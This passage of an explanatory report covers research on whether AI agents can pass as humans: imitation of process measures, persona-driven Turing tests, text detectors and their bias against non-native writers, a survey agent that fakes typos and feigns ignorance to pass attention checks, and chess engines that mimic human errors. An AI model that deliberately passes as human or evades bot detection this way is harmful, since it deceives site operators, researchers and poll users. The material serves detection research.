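For the imitation test, Rmus and colleagues used Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Centaur handles only text, so the test covered three of the 30 tasks. The first was the task with the two rows of hidden numbers. In the second, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player chooses repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. In the third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning.

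The researchers also trained five openly available models of different sizes. One version of each learned to predict people's choices in a task, and another also learned to match their process measures. The distance in the table below is the gap between the average person and the average run of the model on each measure, divided by how much individuals typically vary, so zero would mean identical averages. The last column gives the share of runs judged human by a classifier that had learned from people and from models without this training.

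| Model | Average distance from people | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on people's choices | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on process measures as well | 0.22 | 66% |

Training on human choices therefore removed most of the difference, and training on the process measures removed about half of the rest. Even a perfect imitator would have a distance of roughly 0.1, because the averages of two samples of this size differ by chance. The models trained on process measures were not far from that limit.

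The two columns don't always rank the models in the same order. Of the five models trained on process measures, the largest model had the greatest distance from people, 0.40, but the classifier judged 90.5 percent of its runs to be human, more than for any other model. The smallest model had a distance of only 0.06, and the classifier judged 74 percent of its runs to be human. Matching human averages is evidently not the same as passing for a person, since a classifier can combine several measures and look at individual runs.

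Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers tested models on a different task from the one they were trained on. Models trained on process measures then had an average distance of 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.62 for models trained only on choices. The classifier judged 20 percent of their runs to be human, compared with an average of about 11 percent for the same models without any training on human behaviour, so the training still helped a little.

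Changing the measures within a task had a smaller effect. The classifier classified 39 percent of the runs as human when it used measures left out of the models' training, compared with 66 percent when it used measures included in it. The models had thus learned something about how people do that particular task, but not a general human way of making decisions. An imitator would need to know which task a site would set, and ideally which measures it would use.

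These results come from three text tasks in which a model made a series of choices. The models didn't look at a page, move a pointer or type. A person playing the gambling task in a browser would also produce pauses and pointer movements, and the test doesn't show whether a model could imitate those and the choices at the same time.

### Newer models, and people in a hurry

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are models from 2025. Many of the tasks on which they scored worse than people involved continuous movement, which they received only as separate screenshots. Rmus and colleagues expect newer models to close this gap. Agents' scores would then match people's on more of the 30 tasks, but it is unknown whether the process measures would still give an AUC near 0.88. The classifiers were also trained on runs by the same three agents, so that AUC doesn't show how well they would recognise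 a new agent.

The published instructions told the agents how to do the tasks but did not ask them to act like people. An agent asked to behave like a person might make some deliberate mistakes or choose less consistently. Giving that instruction takes almost no effort, whereas the imitation test required special training and recordings of people. The study did not cover the wide range between an agent that makes no attempt to seem human and one that has learned from human data, where many real imitators would probably fall.

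The human participants had reasons to take the tasks seriously, since they had volunteered for a study and, in at least one task, could earn bonus points for a correct answer. A customer trying to buy a concert ticket before it sells out has a reason to finish as fast as possible, and might uncover one number and guess, or click the same deck of cards ten times. A classifier trained on careful volunteers could mistake this for an agent's behaviour, much as Akamai's detector wrongly flagged people who clicked one link and left. To measure how often a classifier makes this mistake, researchers would have to test people who need to complete the tasks to get something they want.

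## Do typing errors and plain style show that a text is human?

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the source of the Turing test, includes the idea that a machine might make mistakes on purpose to seem human. In the usual version of the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to decide which is which.

One of Turing's sample questions is a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The answer given, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake or say whether a person or a machine made it, but it is a very human one, the result of forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

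Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because its answers would have "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get some sums wrong. He thought a fault in such a machine would probably show up as the wrong kind of mistake. For example, hardly anyone would answer 12 when adding two five-digit numbers.

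### Typing errors and a 13-year-old boy

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest launched in 1990, rewarded the programs that judges found most human-like in typed conversation. The program that won the first contest, in 1991, imitated human typing errors.

The makers of another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine so that judges would forgive its poor grammar and the gaps in its knowledge. Its mistakes were therefore almost useless as evidence that it was a machine, since a real boy writing in a foreign language would also make many. At a contest in June 2014, 33 percent of the judges thought Goostman was human, and the organiser declared it had passed the Turing test.

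That verdict relied on Turing's forecast that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about progress, not the test's pass mark. It also describes a later online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players guessed correctly in 68 percent of games overall, but in only 60 percent of games against a bot.

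### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder version of the test, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. Each judge had a split screen and five minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games with a median length of only eight messages.

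All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 also had a persona, that of a young, introverted person interested in internet culture. The fourth program, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s and makes its replies by rearranging the user's words according to simple rules. This table shows how often judges chose the program as the human, so 50 percent is what guessing would give:

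| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four, twice as often as without it. The persona covered personality and knowledge as well as writing style, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from style.

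However, judges cited style more often than any other reason. They mentioned it in 27 percent of games, for example by saying that a witness had made a typo. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as Turing's sum. Judges were right more often when they based their verdict on how a witness handled questions, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. So excessive accuracy could still reveal a machine, as in Turing's objection, but few judges looked for it.

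Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. This doesn't quite follow, because a judge who decides by style will pick the witness who writes more casually, and that may be the machine. Some judges picked ELIZA because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so they were comparing it with their idea of a polite chatbot more than with a person.

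### When casual language misleads

A test in Finland measured how well judges could tell a person from a model when they relied on language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because less Finnish training text is available and everyday Finnish differs greatly from formal Finnish. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 and saw the two answers side by side. Seventeen judges identified the person correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce.

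Judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, 178 in all. The researchers grouped the verdicts by reason and scored each reason by subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones. A score of 1 means every verdict was right, and a negative score means judges were wrong more often than right.

| Main reason for the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 |
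| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges looked at language first, and relying on it made them less accurate than chance. One judge, for instance, cited a missing comma and colloquial forms like "gonna".

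The other scores are less certain because the two researchers initially disagreed on how to classify 69 of the 178 verdicts, and some of the groups are small. The result for language is larger and statistically clear. People take casual prose as a sign of a person because they associate chatbots with polished prose, but a model can write casually when instructed to.

### How software judges a text

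Software can use evidence that readers don't notice. One kind of text detector measures how predictable the words are. A language model works by giving every possible next word a probability, and text that a model wrote tends to contain words that a model finds likely. Detectors often summarise this as perplexity. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

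Suppose a message to the ticket shop reads "two tickets please" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the text is as hard to predict as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Low perplexity means the text is easy to predict, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

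Perplexity alone is a crude measure because people also write predictable sentences, so more recent detectors make comparisons. DetectGPT alters a text slightly without changing its meaning and checks how much less likely the altered versions are than the original. Binoculars compares the probabilities that different language models give to the same text.

Another kind of detector is a trained classifier, which learns from large collections of texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. It can pick up any regular difference between the two collections, including vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. It can also pick up differences unrelated to who wrote the text, such as topic.

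### What a misspelling changes

If the customer types "tickest", the model may give that word a probability of 1/4,000 instead of 1/4. The perplexity of the three-word message then rises from 4 to 40. In a 300-word text, the same slip would raise it by only about 2 percent, because the calculation averages over all the words. A misspelling can therefore affect a predictability score considerably in a short message and hardly at all in a long one. (Real models split words into smaller pieces, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

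A misspelling doesn't change most other signs of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, such as sentence structure, choice of examples and tone. Its effect on a trained classifier depends on the training data. If the human texts contained many errors and the machine texts none, the classifier may treat an error as evidence of a human writer. Otherwise, the error may have no effect.

An error-free text is also poor evidence that a machine wrote it. The volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' typing study left errors in only 1.2 percent of what they typed. At that rate, more than half of all 40-character messages would have no errors, even without a spelling checker.

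People and software can react differently to a casual style. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various detectors and language models 557 pairs of the San Diego conversations and asked which conversation in each pair contained the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the original judges. The persona lowered the judges' accuracy from 69 to 40 percent. It also lowered the accuracy of two language models acting as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 (from 96 to 59 percent) and GPT-5.5 (from 93 to 58 percent). GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona.

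Hager and colleagues conclude that a persona changes the impression a text gives of its writer but not its underlying statistics. That is plausible, though GPTZero may also have been trained on similar text, since it is newer than the models in the test. It was right only 59 percent of the time about ELIZA, whose replies any reader would find odd but which isn't a language model. Websites usually have only one visitor's text to judge, which is harder than choosing between two conversations. When GPTZero had to label each witness separately, its accuracy was 77 percent.

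### Social media replies that imitate their users

The San Diego persona was the same in every game. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) instead had models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Nine openly available models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts, and the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these from human replies.

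When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform. After the researchers adjusted the models' style in several ways, it was still right 70 to 80 percent of the time. The adjustments mostly fixed superficial differences, such as the number of hashtags and emojis on X. Differences in emotion, including hostility, remained, and average word length became the most useful sign.

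Replies whose style made them harder to detect were less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. On Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the same. A model's replies could therefore sound more human while being further from what that particular user would have said.

An accuracy of 75 percent is well above guessing, but far too low to justify accusing anyone. If machines wrote one in ten replies on a forum and the classifier were equally accurate on human and machine text, people would have written about three-quarters of the replies it flagged. More text from the same account would help, just as a longer session helps a detector that analyses behaviour.

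The result may also be out of date. Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The ninth, with 70 billion, was no better at passing for human, which suggests that size alone doesn't help. But it too is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Pagan and colleagues also trained their classifier on output from the same models they tested it on.

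Casual readers notice much less than this classifier did. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that Reddit discussions written by language models could pass for real ones to human judges. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated news articles by six language models no differently from human-written ones, even when the model was small.

### What experienced readers notice

Some people are much better than others at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles, half written by people and half by OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. Four readers who never used language models for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52 percent of the human ones, which is barely better than guessing. They were nearly as confident as the readers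 who did well.

Five others often used language models for writing or editing. On the same 60 articles, they caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. They eventually read 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI article they took for human. Since the majority flagged none of the 150 human articles, the 3/n rule of thumb suggests that the vote's false positive rate is probably below 2 percent for articles like these.

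The five experienced readers mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53 percent of their explanations. They had learned which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three things, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One reader watched for names. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah. The inexperienced readers thought correct grammar was a sign of a human author, but the experienced ones knew that people make more errors than models do.

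One of the five readers relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing, which proved unreliable. This reader caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The fourth round used a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, which wrote with more contractions and slang, and the reader mistook all but five of its 30 articles for human writing. In the fifth round, the researchers instructed the model to seem human, and the reader caught none. The other four readers, who looked for different signs, each still caught at least 26.

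Knowing one model's habits didn't always help readers recognize another's, either. Another reader, who relied on vocabulary and had never used Claude, missed six of Claude's 30 articles and wrongly flagged nine written by people. All these models are now old, and a reader would have to learn the habits of each new one. Survey researchers have had similar success at spotting answers written by language models, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) suggests this is probably because few people yet try to disguise them.

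### Writers flagged for their English

Detectors that treat predictable words as evidence of a machine will mistake people with a small vocabulary for machines. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays on average, compared with about 5 percent of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two were flagged by none.

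The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which supports the explanation. Liang and colleagues also used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share that detectors flagged rose to 57 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay.

The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, later reported that its own product showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which recounts this reply, also describes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake some autistic writers' style for AI.

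A much larger study has since looked at the effect of correcting people's English. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from a professional editing service, each in its original version and as a human editor had corrected it. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so almost none of those can contain text by ChatGPT, and any flag is a false one. The 13 detectors wrongly flagged anything from 0 to 100 percent of the originals. These are five of them:

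| Detector | Kind | Originals flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Comparison of probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT rate a text as more machine-like and MAGE rate it as more human-like. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes words more predictable, which makes a text look more machine-like to detectors that measure predictability, while classifiers respond to other patterns. Writers therefore can't know whether fixing their grammar will make a detector more or less likely to flag their text. Errors also don't reliably make a text look human to software, although professional editors change much more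 than spelling.

The extreme rates need some caution because the researchers used one fixed threshold for every detector, and a detector that flags everything at that threshold might work tolerably at another. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap that Liang and colleagues found still exists. It included no commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents. It also tested no AI text, so a detector could have had a false-positive rate of zero by never flagging anything. In Russell and colleagues' test, Binoculars flagged no human articles at its strictest setting but caught only 40 percent of the AI ones.

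### Who wrote the text, and who is using the browser?

Most websites get too little text for any of these methods. A name and an email address have no style, and a request for two tickets has very little. Sites that publish reviews, comments or survey answers receive more, but often still less than the 300 words Turnitin requires.

Even a perfect text detector would only show whether a machine wrote the text, while a website's operator usually needs to know whether the visitor is a person. The detector would flag a customer who wrote their own review but had ChatGPT correct it before pasting it in, and it would pass an agent that posted a review written by its owner. A record of the typing could help because, unlike the text, it shows whether a misspelling was made at the keyboard or pasted in with the rest of the review.

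## What has happened where machines imitate human mistakes on purpose?

Even a record of key presses may not show whether a person or a program made a misspelling, because a program can type "tickest", stop, and change it to "tickets". How human this looks depends on how fully the program reproduces the pattern of human errors.

### Four degrees of imitation

Suppose a program often writes to the ticket shop and sometimes types "tickest". It can match people in four respects, roughly in order of difficulty:

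| Degree | What the program gets right about "tickest" |
|---|---|
| Number | It makes the slip about as often as people do. |
| Spread | The delay before it corrects the word varies as people's delays do, mostly short but occasionally long. |
| Dependence | It types more slowly just after the correction, and its next slip tends to repeat this one. |
| Fit to the situation | It makes the slip more often in a last-minute message than in an unhurried one. |

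In statistical terms, the number is an average, and the spread is the distribution of a measure alone. Dependence is how a value varies with the values before it, and fit is how it varies with the circumstances. Shuffling a person's typing delays would preserve the average and the spread but remove the dependence. Replaying a recording preserves all three, but the behaviour may still not fit the page, which is why mouse movements from one test site stood out on another.

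Dependence and fit also take more data to check than an error rate does. A few hundred words are enough to estimate a rough error rate, but to find out whether someone makes more errors when hurrying, a detector needs many errors, some made in a hurry and some not.

### A survey respondent that feigns ignorance

Researchers in psychology and political science often pay people to answer online surveys, through companies that maintain panels of participants. The surveys include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree", to catch people who aren't reading the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as one of these participants.

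The agent, which Westwood calls a synthetic respondent, ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey it received a random persona, including an age, education level, income and home state, and it kept its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. It could also imitate how people fill in a form by varying its reading time with the persona's education, moving the pointer, and typing answers key by key, with typos and corrections.

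The agent failed only ten of 6,000 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. In a later test by the survey company Prolific, the human pass rate was 86 percent. The two tests used different questions, but the agent failed so rarely that it didn't match even the number of mistakes people make.

The agent was better at hiding abilities that few people have. Some researchers ask for things that a language model can do and hardly anyone else can, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7 percent of these requests, varying its wording. It tried a calculus problem most often, but still declined 88.3 percent of the time, and it was mostly playing personas with postgraduate degrees when it did try. When the instructions were for people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent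 always typed 17.

The agent also adjusted its mistakes to the persona. It misspelled words more than three times as often when playing personas with the least education as when playing college graduates. In one answer from a least-educated persona, it wrote about children getting sick from "polution". Westwood had no human sample for comparison, so these errors may reflect a stereotype of less educated people more than how they actually write.

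The personas knew 74.8 percent of the state capitals on average, which Westwood considers unrealistically high. The agent's answers to a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking were also extremely consistent, scoring 0.99 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement across questions. Westwood lists superhuman knowledge and unnaturally perfect consistency among the signs that future detectors could use.

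To save time, Westwood generated the data for the main experiments without the part of the program that imitates reading, pointing and typing. The agent did enter answers on survey pages with a reCAPTCHA badge, but the paper gives no detection rate for its mouse movements or corrected typing errors. So the experiments show that an agent can pass checks on a participant's answers, but not that it would pass behavioural verification.

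### How many fake respondents would change a poll?

Westwood also looked at seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error.

This estimate depends mostly on how close the polls were. If a candidate leads by 20 people in a sample of 1,599, or about 1.3 percentage points, 21 fake supporters of the other candidate reverse the lead. Twenty-one dishonest people could do the same, but agents are cheap. Westwood estimates that using one costs about 5 cents for a survey that pays $1.50. Their operator would still need panel accounts, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll.

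Fake answers could also distort experiments, even if nobody intended it. In a study of public support for military strikes, the agent guessed the researchers' hypothesis more than 84 percent of the time. Its answers then favoured the hypothesis by about 22 percentage points more than the original human participants' answers did.

### Passing one survey and lasting in a panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than repeatedly taking part in a panel without detection. Panel companies keep records of each participant's identity, devices and past behaviour, and can look for odd patterns across all participants. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares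 the two tasks to taking money out of a piggy bank and out of a bank vault.

Litman has a commercial interest in this argument, and so do some of Rothschild's group. One works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly true. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey. But their main distinction is sound, since Westwood never followed an agent through many surveys under one account. The critics, however, offer no test showing that a panel would catch such an agent.

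Prolific has tested detection within a single survey, which 125 people took and five AI agents each took 25 times (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). All the agents had instructions to behave like a person, and Prolific's engineers had built one of them to avoid detection.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
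| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

The last three methods judge only the answers, and they did little better than guessing, which supports Westwood. Mouse tracking worked much better, partly because most of the agents made only 6 to 10 movements per page, compared with 85 for people. Agents asked to behave like a person evidently still didn't move the mouse like one. Gordon warns that researchers would need to set new thresholds for each survey.

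The perfect score came from a product that Prolific sells. That product checks for an automated environment as well as automated behaviour, so it may have caught the agents without measuring how human they seemed. By the 3/n rule of thumb, finding no false positives among 125 people is also consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2.4 percent.

### Are AI agents already answering surveys?

Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents vary widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, researchers applied Prolific's check to 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The check flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and at most 1 percent on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, more like those of traditional bots than those of chatbots. When the researchers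 had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific paid for the study. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to its check.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to reveal AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the tests in person. On Prolific, 6 percent failed. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone who copies answers from a chatbot could fail a test that examines the answers while using an ordinary browser that passes Prolific's check.

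People may also fail such tests. In 2022, two researchers concluded that fewer than 3 percent of the responses they collected on Mechanical Turk came from humans. Litman's team later studied participants with a history of giving bad data and interviewed suspicious ones by video. They found people, many apparently in India, who often had limited English and were answering surveys for the money.

CloudResearch now finds AI agents in its panels. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, puts them at less than 0.1 percent of traffic and describes most as easy to catch and a handful as impressive. This figure leaves out any agents the company failed to detect. CloudResearch has offered $50,000 to anyone whose agent can pass its checks. Under the rules, a team from MIT judges a survey taken by 500 people and 500 agents, and publishes the detection and false positive rates. The results would be much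 better evidence than a company's tests of its own product.

### Matching the average but not the difficult parts

*An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* (Huskey, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with 796 people on a standard test of attention. The agent made a believable number of mistakes, answering correctly 95.8 percent of the time. Its reaction times were skewed to about the same degree as people's, with a few much slower than the rest. But the reaction times clustered around two values, because the agent sometimes failed to detect what was on the screen, and each one depended too strongly on the ones before it. The researchers had to revise the agent repeatedly for this one test, and they think the effort makes widespread use of such agents unlikely for now.

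*Of Bots and Men*, an experiment at Utrecht University by Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, tested whether an agent imitating people responds to each situation as they do. Participants read sentences by choosing, at each step, which of two words came next. The researchers asked an agent to do this as a person would, with about 95 percent accuracy. Its average accuracy and speed were close to people's, but it did not slow down where people did in sentences with one clause nested inside another. It also exaggerated people's pause at the end of a sentence.

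Link and colleagues combined speed, accuracy and the effects of particular words in a classifier, which caught every agent without flagging any people. They then told the agent to imitate people on every measure the classifier used. The classifier still caught the agent 90 percent of the time and flagged no people. The researchers don't report how many runs this involved, so the exact figure may not mean much. A simpler detector that had learned only from human data also caught every agent, but about two-thirds of the participants it flagged were people.

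Unusual reaction times have already caused one false alarm. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suggested that bots might have taken part in one of their Prolific studies, based on the spread of the reaction times and their dependence on one another. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with people's results on a similar offline task and found no good reason for the suspicion. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original team accepted that their measures were insufficient but demonstrated that agents could complete three standard experiments.

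### Ten countermeasures and their weaknesses

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) lists ten ways to discourage or detect AI in online studies and gives a weakness for each. "LLM pollution" is the paper's term for any effect of language models on data that should come from people. This includes people letting a chatbot write some of their answers, agents completing a whole study, and people acting differently because they expect AI to be involved.

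| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Commercial bot filters | May miss agents on a participant's own computer |
| Asking people not to use AI | Can make participants suspicious |
| Instructions in pictures or video | Some models can read screenshots |
| Blocking paste, or requiring speech or video | Recordings raise privacy concerns |
| Questions that AI tends to get wrong | May work only on some models |
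| Hidden text that only a program would read | Advanced agents may ignore it |
| Recording typing and mouse movements | Agents may learn to imitate them |
| Text detectors | Opaque, and may fail on new models |
| Common rules for reporting and refunds | Must balance fairness to participants with researchers' control |
| Shared collections of good practice | Can soon go out of date |

These measures overlapped little in the group's own research. In a pilot study with almost no protection, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several checks. Sixteen participants used the word "hazelnut", which appeared only in an instruction that people couldn't see, but just two of them had a low reCAPTCHA score.

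A few other participants passed every check and gave the same nonsensical answer, word for word. Any one of these answers could have come from a careless person. The researchers noticed the problem only because they compared participants with one another.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes another check, a tool that flags participants who paste text or press too few keys for the length of their answer.

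### Measuring mistakes at chess

Researchers can measure mistakes much more precisely in chess, where online players sometimes cheat by letting an engine choose their moves. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and measures a player's advantage in pawns. The best engines play far better than any person. If the best move leaves a player 0.5 pawns ahead and the player chooses one that leaves them 0.2 ahead, the size of the mistake is 0.3 pawns.

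An average of these losses is not enough to judge a player, because some positions are so easy that anyone would find the best move. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, therefore estimated how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each possible move:

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)ᶜ)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing move i, p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, and the probabilities add up to 1. The loss δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best one, adjusted so that mistakes count for less when one side is far ahead. The other two numbers, s and c, describe the player. According to *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), s matters most for small differences between moves, while c controls how often the player makes large mistakes. Stronger players have a lower s or a higher c.

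Suppose a position offers only three moves. This table uses values of s and c from the range that Regan and Haworth found:

| Player | Best move | 0.1 pawns worse | 0.9 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (s = 0.10, c = 0.50) | 67% | 33% | 0.03% |
| Weaker (s = 0.16, c = 0.45) | 63% | 35% | 1.7% |

The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one makes the serious mistake more than 50 times as often. A cheat who matched only the number of best moves would still have the wrong pattern of errors.

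Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to games between players of similar strength, with ratings from 1600, a typical club player, to 2700, close to the best in the world. They used at least 5,000 positions for each level. Given a player's rating and the positions they faced, the formula then gives the number of best moves and the average loss to expect if the player is honest.

An excess of best moves is easier to detect in a longer record. Suppose the formula gives a player a 50 percent chance of finding the best move in each position, and the player finds it 60 percent of the time. Over 25 positions, that is 15 best moves instead of the expected 12.5, a difference of one standard deviation, which honest players often reach by chance. Over 400 positions, it is 240 instead of 200, a difference of four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 cases.

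Like Regan and Haworth's model, this calculation treats every move as independent of the one before. Regan and Haworth acknowledge that a player's successive moves are often part of one plan. Their model accounts for one part of how mistakes fit the situation, the difficulty of each position, but ignores how mistakes depend on each other.

### Engines that make human mistakes

An ordinary chess engine stands out in this comparison because it plays too well. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built an engine called Maia that learned from human games, with separate versions for ratings between 1100 and 1900. Maia predicted between 46 and 52 percent of people's moves, depending on the version and the player. The conventional engines Stockfish and Leela predicted at most 46 percent at any level.

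Maia therefore tends to make the same mistakes as people of a certain rating, in the same positions. A player who copied the moves of the 1500 version would probably look like an ordinary 1500-rated player in a comparison of errors. But they would also win about as often as one, so a cheat would gain little unless their own level was lower than that. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) explains that the same kind of engine can also help detectors, by providing a baseline for how people in general, or one particular player, would choose moves.

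The imitation is incomplete in ways that show up only over many moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia with Leela and found that Maia favors captures, checks and castling, as people do. People also tend to overlook good backward moves, but Maia was no less likely than Leela to play them.

The largest gap was in play under time pressure. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the newest version of Maia, leaves out all positions after a player first has fewer than 30 seconds left, in both training and testing. According to *UniMaia* (2026), tests of engines that imitate human play commonly exclude moves made under severe time pressure. The published accuracy figures are therefore little guide to how well these engines imitate people who are in the greatest hurry.

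*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared versions of an engine that imitates people, with and without access to the clock. People who were critically short of time averaged 1.2 seconds per move. The version without the clock predicted 3.1 seconds, and its average loss was about 0.15 pawns per move smaller than people's. It would have played too well and too slowly, which the paper calls "a conspicuous tell". The version with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and its average loss was within about 0.01 pawns of the human figure.

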